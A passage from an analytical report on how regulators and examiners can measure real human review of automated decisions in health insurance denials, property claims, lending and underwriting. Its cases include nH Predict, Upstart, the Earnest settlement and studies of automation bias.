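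NaviHealth's training material also put the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed with the forecast. If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, coordinators were told to reply that the program had compared the patient with similar people nationwide, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said it intended the document to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay. A nurse with good evidence could have answered the question, but a coordinator who asks it is starting from the forecast and asking for reasons to depart from it, rather than starting from the patient's condition.

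UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It says that only medical directors deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the program. Coordinators use the forecast to plan for discharge and to help decide when to review whether the patient still needs care. The company also says that naviHealth does not use the program for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, and that coordinators stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the forecasts "are estimates only" (*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*).

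An earlier case is hard to reconcile with part of this account. In 2019 nH Predict forecast that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer, which had hired naviHealth to manage such stays, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day forecast when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative." The case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth and involved another company's plan, so it is weak evidence about current practice, but it does show that a doctor's reasoning about coverage can include a forecast.

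UnitedHealth's account and the former coordinators' account can both be largely true. A medical director may examine every file they receive, while the target affects which files reach them and what the coordinator recommends. Coordinators risk missing the target if they approve longer stays, but not if they refer the case for denial. An examiner who interviewed only the medical directors would miss this pressure.

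One way to test the program's influence is to compare the date each patient's cover ended with the forecast date. If reviewers judge patients individually, the differences should be spread out. A cluster at zero would be suspicious but not conclusive, because UnitedHealth says coordinators use the forecast to help schedule reviews, and that alone would produce denials around the forecast date. The share of reviews on that date that lead to an extension would be better evidence. Discovery may eventually supply it, since the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over evaluation and discipline records and leaves the program's role in coverage decisions for later in the case.

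### Change in the denial rate after automation

If software has replaced a reviewer's judgment, the insurer's denial rate may change when the software is introduced. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute prior authorization requests rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, it rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. The company's denial rate for all services rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over those three years, so an examiner who looked at just the overall rate would have missed the increase in post-acute denials.

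UnitedHealthcare was introducing several kinds of automation at the time, including an "Auto Authorization Model" that approved some requests automatically and left the rest for staff. The model sorted requests based on how often the company denied the service, the potential for fraud or waste, and how much the company could save by not paying people to review them.

In April 2021 a company committee heard that in initial testing of the model, staff had handled cases faster and there had been "an increase in adverse determination rate." The minutes attribute the increase to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review," meaning evidence against the treatment. The following month the committee tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether staff should handle some of the requests that the model decided automatically. Members were also concerned about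 the cost of more manual reviews in the division that ran Medicare Advantage plans.

The model did not issue the denials. The subcommittee's staff understood the minutes to mean that clinicians using the technology denied more requests. This could have happened because the model helped them find relevant evidence, as the company believed, or because they took it as a sign that they should deny a request when the model did not approve it.

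An insurer could test which explanation is right by giving the additional denials, mixed with a similar number of approved requests, to doctors who don't know the earlier outcomes. If the doctors deny the same requests, the old process was too lenient, but if they approve many of them, the model has made clinicians too strict.

The committee's minutes do not establish that this model caused the rise in post-acute denials, because other changes happened at about the same time as both. UnitedHealthcare was moving the management of post-acute care to naviHealth, and 2022 was naviHealth's first full year managing the company's skilled nursing admissions. Some insurers had also relaxed their requirements during the pandemic, which could have made the 2020 rate unusually low. That cannot explain the whole increase, however, because the rate was even lower in 2019, at 8.7%.

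Denials can also rise without any new software. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after the company held training sessions about such requests. Trainers described these hospitals as a "high-cost intervention" and urged reviewers to ask the doctors recommending them "surprise questions". The subcommittee found no evidence of how much Humana used automation to deny requests. People may have made all of these decisions while closely following the company's instructions.

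Denials per member can also rise while the denial rate stays stable. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care changed little between 2019 and 2022, but the number of requests it put through prior authorization rose by 57.5%, while its enrollment grew by about 40%. At a constant denial rate, that is roughly 12% more denials per member. An examiner should therefore ask for denials per 1,000 members as well as denials per 100 requests.

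### Overturn rate

The largest recent set of appeals data comes from a June 2026 HHS OIG study of nursing-facility admissions, which also supplied the rates for the cost example above. The study covered requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024. According to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for post-acute and long-term care, these insurers had 29.3 million members, or about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment. They denied 12% of requests overall, but individual insurers' denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%.

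The insurers themselves reversed 95% of the denials that patients and providers appealed, so unsympathetic outside reviewers do not explain the high rate. HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients medically necessary care, and it was also concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

The study cannot show how many of those unappealed denials were wrong, because appealed cases are not a random sample. People appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all denials. They upheld fewer than 1% of all denials on appeal. If every denial had gone to appeal, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 17% to 99%.

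A random sample of denials avoids this problem. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an earlier HHS OIG study examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13% should have been approved. That sample covered all types of service, and insurers may have changed their practices since, so the 13% is not directly comparable with the 95%. Still, the gap is a reason not to read the overturn rate as an error rate. Reviewing a random sample costs more than counting appeals, but it gives much better evidence of how often denials are wrong.

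The June 2026 study also did not measure AI use or reviewers' time. An insurer could reach a 95% overturn rate without software, through poor training or a policy of refusing first and reconsidering if anyone objects. The study did not test nH Predict either, although naviHealth processed half of the requests. It covers admissions in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization a year earlier. The lawsuit centers on coverage terminations, which happen after the patient is admitted.

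Missing paperwork may explain some reversals. One reviewer can reasonably deny a request because the file is incomplete, and another can reasonably approve it once the records arrive. UnitedHealthcare employees discussed this problem in January 2023, after "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care, as one of them wrote in an email. About 15% of naviHealth's prior authorization requests were still arriving through a different online portal, and an employee said naviHealth's own checklist made follow-up questions much less likely. According to Becker's, in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials in June 2024. If incomplete files were the main cause, the company had not solved the problem by then. An examiner can check this explanation by counting the reversals that relied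 on a document the first reviewer did not have.

Overturn rates were much lower for other kinds of post-acute care. Insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term acute care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). The first reviews may have been better for these kinds of care, or the second reviews may have been no more careful than the first, as when a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial of the vitamin D test. A low overturn rate is reassuring only if the person who hears the appeal examines the case from scratch.

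The appeal rate needs checking too. Patients in the UnitedHealth lawsuit originally alleged that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist, far below the 18% that HHS OIG found for nursing-facility admissions. According to ProPublica, patients appealed about one in five prior authorization denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans and won about 80% of those appeals, but Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PxDx denial. People have more reason to appeal over a nursing-home stay than over a bill for a few hundred dollars, so overturn rates are least informative for small claims, which insurers also have the most reason to process quickly.

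The HHS OIG study also found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Those residents may need an admission less often because they already receive some care where they live. Reviewers may also be applying a general assumption about residents instead of examining each request. An examiner could read a sample of the files to see whether the reasons for denial differ from patient to patient.

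### Car and home claims

An insurer can pay a simple car or home claim without an adjuster, the employee who normally assesses the damage. The customer reports the loss in an app and uploads photographs. Software checks the policy, estimates the repair cost and scores the claim for signs of fraud. If the amount is small and the fraud score is low, the insurer can pay at once. Otherwise the software sends the claim to an adjuster, which makes this a form of review by exception.

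*AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that State Farm, Allstate, Progressive, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and USAA all use AI in daily underwriting and claims work. This does not show what share of claims any of them settles without an adjuster, or how much each saves by doing so. Both figures would need to come from the same insurer and cover the same types of claim, because a company that handles mostly broken windscreens will automate more, and spend less per claim, than one that handles mostly house fires.

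Claims Journal also cites industry surveys in which an average car claim took 22.3 days to resolve and an average home claim 23.9 days. Those numbers measure how long customers waited. They don't show how much time adjusters spent on each claim, because a claim can sit in a queue for three weeks and then get ten minutes of an adjuster's time.

The measures from health insurance need adapting here, because the usual dispute is about how much the insurer will pay. If software values a car repair at $2,400 and the garage charges $3,100, the customer is $700 short, but the insurer's denial rate does not change because it approved the claim. A better equivalent of the overturn rate would be the share of automated payments that the insurer later increases, along with the size of the increase. Like an appeal, this depends on someone objecting, so the data would not capture customers who accept the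 first payment.

Too much review can also be a problem if the insurer imposes it unevenly. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a federal lawsuit filed in Illinois in 2022, Black homeowners allege that the company's automated claims screening subjected them to more paperwork and longer delays than white homeowners. Long review times would not rebut that allegation and might support it. The relevant measures are how often the software sends similar claims from different groups to an adjuster and how long each group then waits.

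For car and home insurance, regulators have no public counterpart to the Senate's internal documents or HHS OIG's appeals data, so it would be wrong to assume either that these insurers review claims as PxDx did or that their adjusters examine every reduced payment. An examiner could start by asking an insurer for all claims on which it paid less than the customer requested, then checking how many an adjuster had opened before payment.

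## Measuring human review in loan and insurance underwriting

Many lenders have openly and lawfully removed human review from consumer loans. US credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, but not to have a person examine the application, and some lenders advertise how few of their loans involve staff. Unlike at Cigna, an examiner of such a lender has no reviewer's signature to question, and instead needs to find out which decisions people still make and whether the software makes the others correctly.

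Some loans carry stricter terms, such as FHA's rule against refusals based solely on the automated assessment. But that rule is a condition of the federal insurance, and it doesn't apply to a bank's ordinary personal loans or credit cards. In a chapter on credit cards, FDIC (2024) accepts that the approval process may be "automated, judgmental, or a combination thereof," where "judgmental" means a person decides.

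### How software decides a loan application

Suppose someone applies online for a $10,000 personal loan. The applicant enters their income, their job and the loan's purpose, and the lender's software adds a credit report and perhaps bank account records.

A lender may filter out some applicants before it scores them. Earnest, a US student lender, ran applications through three stages, which it called "prescreen decline," "quick decline" and "risk score," according to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* that settled the Massachusetts Attorney General's case against the company. In the first two stages, "knockout rules" automatically refused anyone who missed a set threshold. With credit cards, selection can start even earlier. The FDIC points out that a bank has in effect begun underwriting when it removes people from its mailing list. Those people never apply, so they don't appear in refusal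 statistics.

A model then turns the data into a score, such as an estimated chance of default, and the software compares the score with a cut-off like the 26% in the Penn State example.

The next step is verification. Software checks the applicant's identity, income and bank account, and may pass the file to an employee if something does not match. That employee decides whether a payslip is genuine, but does not judge whether the applicant is a good risk. The Earnest settlement's definition of judgmental underwriting likewise excludes staff who only verify identity or income, check documents or look for fraud. A lender can therefore have many people working on applications without giving any of them the power to change a refusal.

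The score also sets the interest rate. Suppose a loan lasts one year and the lender recovers nothing after a default. If the chance of default is p, the lender must charge interest of p ÷ (1 − p) to break even, before its own funding costs. The break-even rate is 5.3% when the chance of default is 5%, and 11.1% when it is 10%. On a $10,000 loan, an applicant whose risk the model wrongly puts at 10% instead of 5% would pay about $585 more. The lender's refusal rate does not include this adverse decision because the applicant still gets the loan.

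If the software refuses the application, it can also pick the factors that lowered the score most and print them in the refusal notice. No employee needs to take part in any of these steps.

### Upstart's automation rate

Upstart, a US company that runs an AI lending marketplace for more than 100 banks and credit unions, publishes the share of its loans made with "no human intervention by Upstart." In August 2026, it reported a share of 91% for the second quarter (Upstart, 2026). The share was 92% a year earlier, so it stayed nearly level while the number of loans grew by half.

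Upstart's automation rate covers only the loans it made. In the first quarter, it made 425,356 loans, or 18.5% of the rate inquiries it considered legitimate (Upstart, 2026). That implies about 2.3 million inquiries, of which nearly 1.9 million did not lead to a loan. Some of those people rejected the offer or borrowed elsewhere, and others did not qualify. The automation rate that quarter was 91%, so roughly 387,000 loans were processed without staff and 38,000 involved staff. An examiner interested in adverse decisions would need the same breakdown for refusals. The automated share of refusals could easily be higher, because a lender has little reason to verify the documents of someone who has already failed the cut-off.

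The words "by Upstart" also matter because a partner bank's own staff could review an application without affecting the 91%. These banks are the lenders of record, as Pape (2026) explains in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* An examiner should ask both Upstart and the partner bank about human review. Upstart plans to open a national bank that would become the "primary originator" of its loans, so one company would then run the software and be legally responsible for most decisions.

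Automation is much less advanced in home lending. In Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Paul Gu said more than a quarter of the company's home loans in the first quarter were fully automated. These loans are home equity lines of credit, which let owners borrow against their homes up to a limit. They took an average of six days from application to signing, while Gu put the industry average at roughly 40.

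Because the rates differ so much between products, a change in the overall rate can mislead. Suppose a lender fully automates 95% of its personal loans and 25% of its home loans. If home loans grow from 2% to 10% of its business, the overall rate falls from about 94% to 88%, even though the lender has not added any reviewers.

### Why personal loans, car loans and mortgages differ

A personal loan usually has no collateral. The lender relies on the borrower's promise and on data it can obtain electronically, so software can handle every step from receiving the application to paying out the loan.

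With a car loan, the lender also needs a claim on the vehicle. Someone has to value the car, record the lender's interest in the title and get the buyer's signature, often at a dealership. About a quarter of Upstart's sales through dealers in early 2026 used a remote signature, which suggests most buyers still signed in person. A mortgage also requires an appraisal, a search of the property's ownership records and, in many places, a notary.

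Upstart counts a personal loan as fully automated only if nobody at the company had to act between the rate request and the payout. For car and home loans, it applies this test only up to approval, because local requirements and outside parties can make human action necessary after that. The 91% figure therefore combines a stricter test for personal loans with a looser one for the others.

The extra people involved in a mortgage do not necessarily provide human review. An appraiser can stop a loan by finding that the house is worth too little, and a notary can refuse to witness a signature, but neither can approve an applicant the software has rejected. The size of the loan is a better reason to expect review in mortgage lending. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, half an hour of an underwriter's time costs $30, which is 0.3% of a $10,000 personal loan but 0.01% of a $300,000 mortgage.

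### Measures for lending

Minutes per case and overturn rates are of little use where no person decides and few applicants appeal. These measures fit lending better:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Share decided without a person | Automated decisions divided by all decisions, with approvals and refusals kept apart | Decision logs |
| Second-look rate | Automated refusals that a person re-examined, divided by all automated refusals | File-access logs, reviewers' notes |
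| Exception rate | Decisions that depart from the lender's policy or its software's recommendation, divided by all decisions | Approval records, pricing adjustments |
| Accuracy of stated reasons | Sampled refusal notices that name the main reasons, divided by all notices sampled | Refusal notices, model inputs and scores |
| Outcomes by group | Refusal rate for each group of applicants, and default rate for each group of borrowers | Application and repayment data |

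In a "second look", a person re-examines an application after the software has refused it. Lenders also use the term for passing a refused application to another lender with looser criteria, which involves no human review.

Suppose that software refuses 4,000 applications, and that staff re-examine 400 of them and approve 60. The lender can truthfully report that its reviewers reverse 15% of the refusals they see. But 90% of refused applicants got no second look, and the reviewers reversed only 1.5% of all refusals. If the lender chose the 400 applicants closest to the cut-off, the 15% probably overstates how many of the others deserved a loan. If it chose the 400 at random, it can expect that its reviewers would also have approved about 15% of the other 3,600, or 540 applicants.

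Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2024) defines an exception as an application whose outcome is not fully consistent with the lender's credit and pricing policies. An exception can involve the decision or the terms of the loan. An examiner should separate exceptions that helped applicants from those that hurt them, because a 4% exception rate could mean that staff approved good applicants who had failed the lender's criteria or that they rejected applicants who had passed. The examiner should also count pricing exceptions separately, since a lender that makes almost no exceptions on approval may still let staff change the interest rate.

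A very low exception rate may mean that the software is so good that reviewers rarely find a reason to disagree, or that reviewers are approving whatever it recommends. A very high rate suggests that staff, rather than the written policy, are deciding the loans, which is what Massachusetts said happened at Earnest.

### Staff discretion at Earnest

On July 10, 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that Earnest would pay $2.5 million to settle the state's allegations (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation, so the details below are the state's account, which no court has tested.

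Earnest's models recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Under the company's written policies, only a senior credit officer or a credit committee could approve an exception. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on both approval and interest rate. Earnest had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and did not routinely record them. Without records, neither the company nor an examiner could have calculated a reliable exception rate.

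The underwriters had a five-page appendix of factors to consider, but no guidance on how to weigh them against one another. They based their judgment partly on a theory that certain degrees and careers predict a high income. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount even if the model's score indicated a higher rate. A single manual adjustment could move an application across the approval threshold. In internal messages, employees worried that colleagues were misapplying the adjustments, and they discussed individual underwriters' biases. Some applicants with similar finances got different results.

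These underwriters met most of the definition of human review because they looked at individual cases and had the authority to change the outcome. Massachusetts nevertheless alleged that their use of discretion was unfair or deceptive, because nobody had set standards for it or checked the results. A law that requires human review without also requiring written criteria and a record of each override could end up requiring the kind of discretion the state objected to.

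The settlement could also lead lenders to limit reviewers' discretion. In *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, the law firm FBT Gibbons advises lenders to prohibit discretionary judgment that departs from written policy or lacks approval from senior underwriters or the credit committee. Following this advice makes a lender's decisions more consistent, but it leaves front-line reviewers less able to correct mistakes. Lenders may find that the cheapest way to comply is to ban all overrides of the model.

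Earnest agreed to keep a record for each application showing the data used, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, the decision, the price and whether the borrower later fell behind. An examiner could calculate most of the measures in the table from records like these, but would still need the refusal notice to judge the stated reasons and a log of what the reviewer opened to judge the quality of any second look.

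### Checking the reasons for refusal

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell refused applicants the specific reasons for the refusal. Applicants can then correct an error or improve their position before applying again. Examiners can also test the stated reasons, even when no person took part in the decision.

An examiner can test a refusal notice by comparing it with the calculation behind it. Suppose a lender's cut-off is 620 points and an applicant scores 590, having lost 45 points because of the school they attended and 15 because of a short credit history. The notice gives only the short credit history as the reason. If the examiner restores those 15 points, the score rises to 605, which is still below the cut-off. If the examiner restores the 45 points instead, the score rises to 635 and the applicant gets the loan. The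 short credit history did lower the score, but the notice left out the applicant's school, which decided the case.

Earnest's notices had a similar defect, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Employees who refused an application chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used information about education, such as the rank of the applicant's school and the type of degree, but some versions of the menu left some of this information out. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another one.

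Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons for refusals. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the application without being able to see how it had reached its result, and could do little more than guess. Adding an employee to an automated process does not make the reasons more accurate unless the employee can see what drove the score.

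On September 30, 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) published *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report on the year's penalties. It announced a €492,000 fine against an unnamed financial company whose software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, with no person involved in the process. When the customers asked why, the company did not give them adequate information.

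HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), its annual report for 2025, adds that the replies were too general for the customers to understand the decisions. Under the EU's data protection regulation, when a company collects the data, it must explain the criteria its system uses. If a refused applicant asks, the company must also explain which factors decided their case.

The fine was for failing to explain the refusals, not for automating them. But Article 22 of the regulation gives applicants the right to have a person review an automated refusal, and HmbBfDI reasoned that they can use this right only if they know why the company refused them. An applicant who is told only that they did not meet the lender's criteria has nothing specific to dispute, and a reviewer who receives such a complaint has little to look for.

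The company accepted the fine and agreed with HmbBfDI on new wording that explains a refusal while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. HmbBfDI reduced the penalty considerably because of this cooperation. The agreed wording is evidence against an objection lenders sometimes raise, that they cannot explain a refusal without giving away their model.

### Refusals and defaults by group

A reviewer who reads one application at a time is unlikely to notice that a model scores a whole group of applicants too harshly. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the "cohort default rate," the average rate at which a school's former students default on their loans. Applicants lost points if their school had a high rate. Massachusetts alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, and that Earnest never tested its models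 for such effects.

A rule has what lawyers call a disparate impact when it does not mention race but still falls more heavily on one racial group. Cobalt Intelligence's *Massachusetts Took $2.5M Over AI Underwriting* reports that federal law has dropped disparate impact as a legal theory for lending, but measuring it is just as informative whatever its legal status.

Refusal rates alone cannot show whether a model is fair, because groups may differ in their finances, but default rates among approved applicants help. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 550 of 1,000 from another, and 10% of the first group's borrowers default compared with 7% of the second's. It looks as though the lender demanded more of the second group and turned away people who would have repaid.

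The second group's approved borrowers could also default less often under an identical standard if that group consisted mostly of very safe and very risky applicants, with few in between. The examiner should therefore compare borrowers from each group who only just passed. If those from the second group default at 15% and those from the first at 25%, the model is overstating the second group's risk.

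A lender can estimate how many of the applicants it refuses would have repaid by approving a small random sample of them. Under the earlier assumptions about profit and loss, a $10,000 loan to someone with a 30% chance of default loses $550 on average. A sample of 200 such loans would cost about $110,000, a modest amount for a large lender, but the lender would have to avoid lending to people whom the debt would harm.

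Data on applicants' race also vary by type of loan. US mortgage lenders collect this information, but lenders are generally not allowed to ask for it on a personal loan, so testers estimate it from names and addresses. Those estimates are often wrong for individuals but can reveal a large difference between groups.

FBT Gibbons also recommends matched-pair testing, which looks for applicants with similar finances but different outcomes. This works well for finding inconsistent decisions by staff, but it can miss a bad input in a model, since two applicants from the same school would lose the same number of points. An examiner needs both kinds of test when a lender uses both people and software.

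### The case for automated underwriting

The problems at Earnest are a good argument for automation. Software with fixed rules gives two applicants with identical data the same answer, whoever is on duty. It is also easier to test, because an examiner can run 10,000 old applications through a model, change one input and see which decisions change. An examiner can't test an underwriter this way, and the underwriter may not remember the reasons for a refusal last month.

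Automated underwriting can also choose borrowers better. The strongest evidence is the randomized experiment in *Rise of the Machines*, in which automated underwriting produced higher profits and fewer defaults than human underwriting. Random assignment matters because most comparisons start from loans that human underwriters approved. If underwriters refuse 400 of 1,000 applicants, a researcher can check how well a model ranks the 600 who received loans, but not whether it would have been right to approve some of the 400. If the lender instead assigns applications to people or software at random, both work with the same mix of applicants, and the researcher can compare the loans each one makes.

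Profit and default rates measure the lender's success. A model could improve both while refusing more people who would have repaid, or while making most of its mistakes in one group. To show that applicants benefit too, a study would need to report approval rates at the same level of risk, separately for each group.

Upstart's own results have the same limitation. The company said in May 2026 that its last 12 quarterly batches of loans were returning an average of 6.5 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, and that the worst batch was 3.85 points ahead. This is evidence that a highly automated lender need not make reckless loans, but it does not show how human underwriters would have done with the same applicants, and it leaves out everyone Upstart turned away.

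Some human judgment also remains after a decision is automated. Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard, for which people chose the variables and weights they expected to predict default. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that these choices were arbitrary, and that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier decisions. If so, replacing the underwriters with the new model would have made their habits permanent and applied them to every applicant.

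The case for removing the reviewer is therefore strongest for small, unsecured loans, where a lender makes many similar decisions and soon learns which borrowers repay. It is weaker where a decision depends on soft information, as with the small-business loans in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. A lender that removes the reviewer for either kind of loan should be able to show its outcomes by group and the accuracy of its refusal notices, because no person is there to catch errors.

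### Life insurance without a medical examination

Traditionally, life insurance applicants gave blood and urine samples and had a physical examination, and an underwriter read the results. In accelerated underwriting, the insurer relies on the applicant's answers and on outside data such as prescription and driving records. If software rates the risk as low enough, the insurer offers a policy without an examination. Otherwise, it usually sends the applicant through the traditional process.

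This is review by exception, and it is less severe than an automated loan refusal because a poor score leads first to a medical test. But some applicants will give up when they learn they need one. An examiner should ask how many of the applicants diverted by the software never finish applying, since the insurer may record them as withdrawals.

Insurers can check the software by giving full examinations to a random sample of the people it would have accepted. This shows how often it accepts someone whose health is worse than it predicted, which is the mistake that costs the insurer money. To find the opposite mistake, an examiner can count how many of the people the software diverted got the best price after their examination.

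### Commercial insurance

Insurance for businesses has kept more of its human review because each risk comes with a large, irregular set of documents. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, write that full automation of these decisions "remains rare." Insurers first used AI to extract data, detect fraud and sort requests for cover from brokers.

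Roy and Singh tested a system in which an AI agent reads a submission and recommends that the insurer accept it, decline it or refer it for more work. A second AI agent looks for errors and unsupported statements, the first revises its recommendation once, and a human underwriter makes the decision. They ran the system on 500 test cases, of which 100 were simple, 250 standard and 150 complex.

| Result on 500 cases | One AI agent | With the second agent's criticism |
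|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that matched the experts' decision | 92% | 96% |
| Rate of unsupported statements | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risks wrongly recommended for acceptance | 18 | 5 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

The manual process took a median of 120 minutes. Its accuracy was 100% by definition, because the study treated the experts' agreed decision as the correct answer. The results therefore show how closely the system imitates good underwriters, not whether it predicts losses better than they do. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025, so a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes.

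An examiner can use the 96% figure to check the human underwriter. If a system is wrong in 4% of cases, a reviewer who examines 500 recommendations carefully should change about 20. If the insurer's records show only two changes, either its system is much better than the one in the study or the reviewer is missing most of the errors. The insurer can find out which with a blind review of a random sample, like the one suggested for UnitedHealthcare's denials.

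Triage is harder to check because it may not produce a decision. If the software puts a submission at the bottom of the queue, the broker may get cover elsewhere before an underwriter opens the file, and the insurer will have turned away a customer without recording a refusal. The figure to ask for is the number of unquoted submissions that no underwriter opened.

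## Checking whether the reviewer improves decisions

A reviewer can spend ten minutes on a file without improving on the software's recommendation. How much people lose when a firm cuts review depends on how many mistakes its reviewers were correcting and how many they were adding.

Suppose software makes recommendations on 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of those but wrongly change 19 of the 950 correct recommendations, so the firm ends up with 39 wrong decisions instead of 50. The firm then buys better software that gets only 20 in 1,000 wrong. The reviewers still correct 60% of the mistakes and spoil 2% of the correct recommendations, so they now correct 12 mistakes and add about 20. The firm ends up with about 28 wrong decisions, when it would have had 20 without the reviewers.

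### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to trust software too much and check its output too little. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) describes two forms, errors of omission and errors of commission. An adjuster makes an error of omission by ignoring a suspicious claim because the fraud model did not flag it. A doctor makes an error of commission by signing a denial even though the medical record supports the treatment.

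*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy fell too.

Better software can make reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes each. Recruiters with a high-quality AI read the resumes less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In the example above, the reviewers' catch rate stayed at 60% after the firm improved its software, but Dell'Acqua's result suggests that it would fall.

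In a randomized trial of bail hearings, judges often disagreed with a risk score, which tended to be harsher than they were (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on such scores, found no evidence that judges use them as a shortcut. But it also cites earlier research in which workload affected how people respond to automated advice, so these findings about judges are weak evidence of how a doctor with a long queue of claims would behave.

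Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) studied a child-abuse hotline where some staff had seen wrong risk scores because of a software fault. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, presumably because they also had the caller's account. Green, who generally doubts that people can oversee algorithms, accepts that hotline staff overrode many of the errors.

Fatigue also reduces a reviewer's value. At the small-business lender in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, loan officers added less profit during peak hours and on working days around national holidays. In July 2024 the lender began judging officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Officers then made better use of soft information, but fatigue hurt their decisions more than before, so better incentives evidently do not make up for an excessive workload.

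The slowest loss is reviewers' skill, because people who stop deciding cases themselves get less practice at the judgment they need to spot the software's mistakes. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, cites a 2025 study in which experienced endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, became worse at detecting them after routine work with AI. Bauer's paper itself presents a theoretical model, so the evidence here is the endoscopy study, which comes from medicine rather than insurance or lending.

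A firm can get around this loss, at least for a while, as the small-business lender did. It used software to decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought people back by recruiting experienced loan officers from other financial institutions rather than rehiring its former ones. This solution depends on other lenders continuing to train people, and there would have been far fewer experienced officers to hire if all of them had automated at the same time.

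### Experiments on loan decisions

In March 2019 Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 732 people recruited online to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Each person judged 40 real loans made by the online lender Lending Club. One group saw seven facts about each loan and its applicant, while the other groups also saw a risk score calculated from those facts.

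The researchers scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared error. Someone who gave a 30% chance of default to a borrower who repaid would score 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| Who made the estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| People without the risk score | 0.757 |
| People with the risk score, told the outcome after each case | 0.779 |
| People with the risk score | 0.802 |
| People who guessed first, then saw the risk score | 0.813 |
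| The risk score alone | 0.823 |

People predicted more accurately with the risk score than without it, but less accurately than the score alone. They could not reliably tell when the score's advice was good or bad, and in two of the groups the more confident participants did worse. Making their own estimate before seeing the score helped, partly because participants learned from comparing the two. Telling them how each loan turned out did not help, because they began to give estimates near 0% or 100%.

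In a parallel experiment, 1,156 people judged whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release. When the risk score was higher than the estimate people made without it, participants moved about halfway towards the score for Black defendants, but 12% of the way for white defendants. Reviewers can therefore treat groups differently even when the score is equally well calibrated for each group.

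These participants were not loan officers, and they had only the same seven facts as the model, which was trained on many thousands of loans. They could improve on its score only by using those facts better than it did. The results give reason for caution about reviewers who see only the software's inputs, but they provide little evidence about a loan officer who can call the applicant.

Professionals have done better in field experiments. Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 businesses that sold goods on credit and used a machine-generated model to assess customers. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, the half given more discretion to depart from the model reduced their credit risk more, on average, than the others did. The gain was larger for private customers without social media accounts, about whom the model probably had less data.

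In *The Power of Disagreement*, evaluators reviewed loan applications with an algorithm, and the researchers varied how much information the evaluators had. The algorithm was already accurate, so the gains came from a few cases in which evaluators noticed that its stated reasons contradicted each other, according to Tian Lu, one of the researchers, in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Lu said the evaluators kept qualified applicants from being refused without approving significantly more bad loans, but those who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

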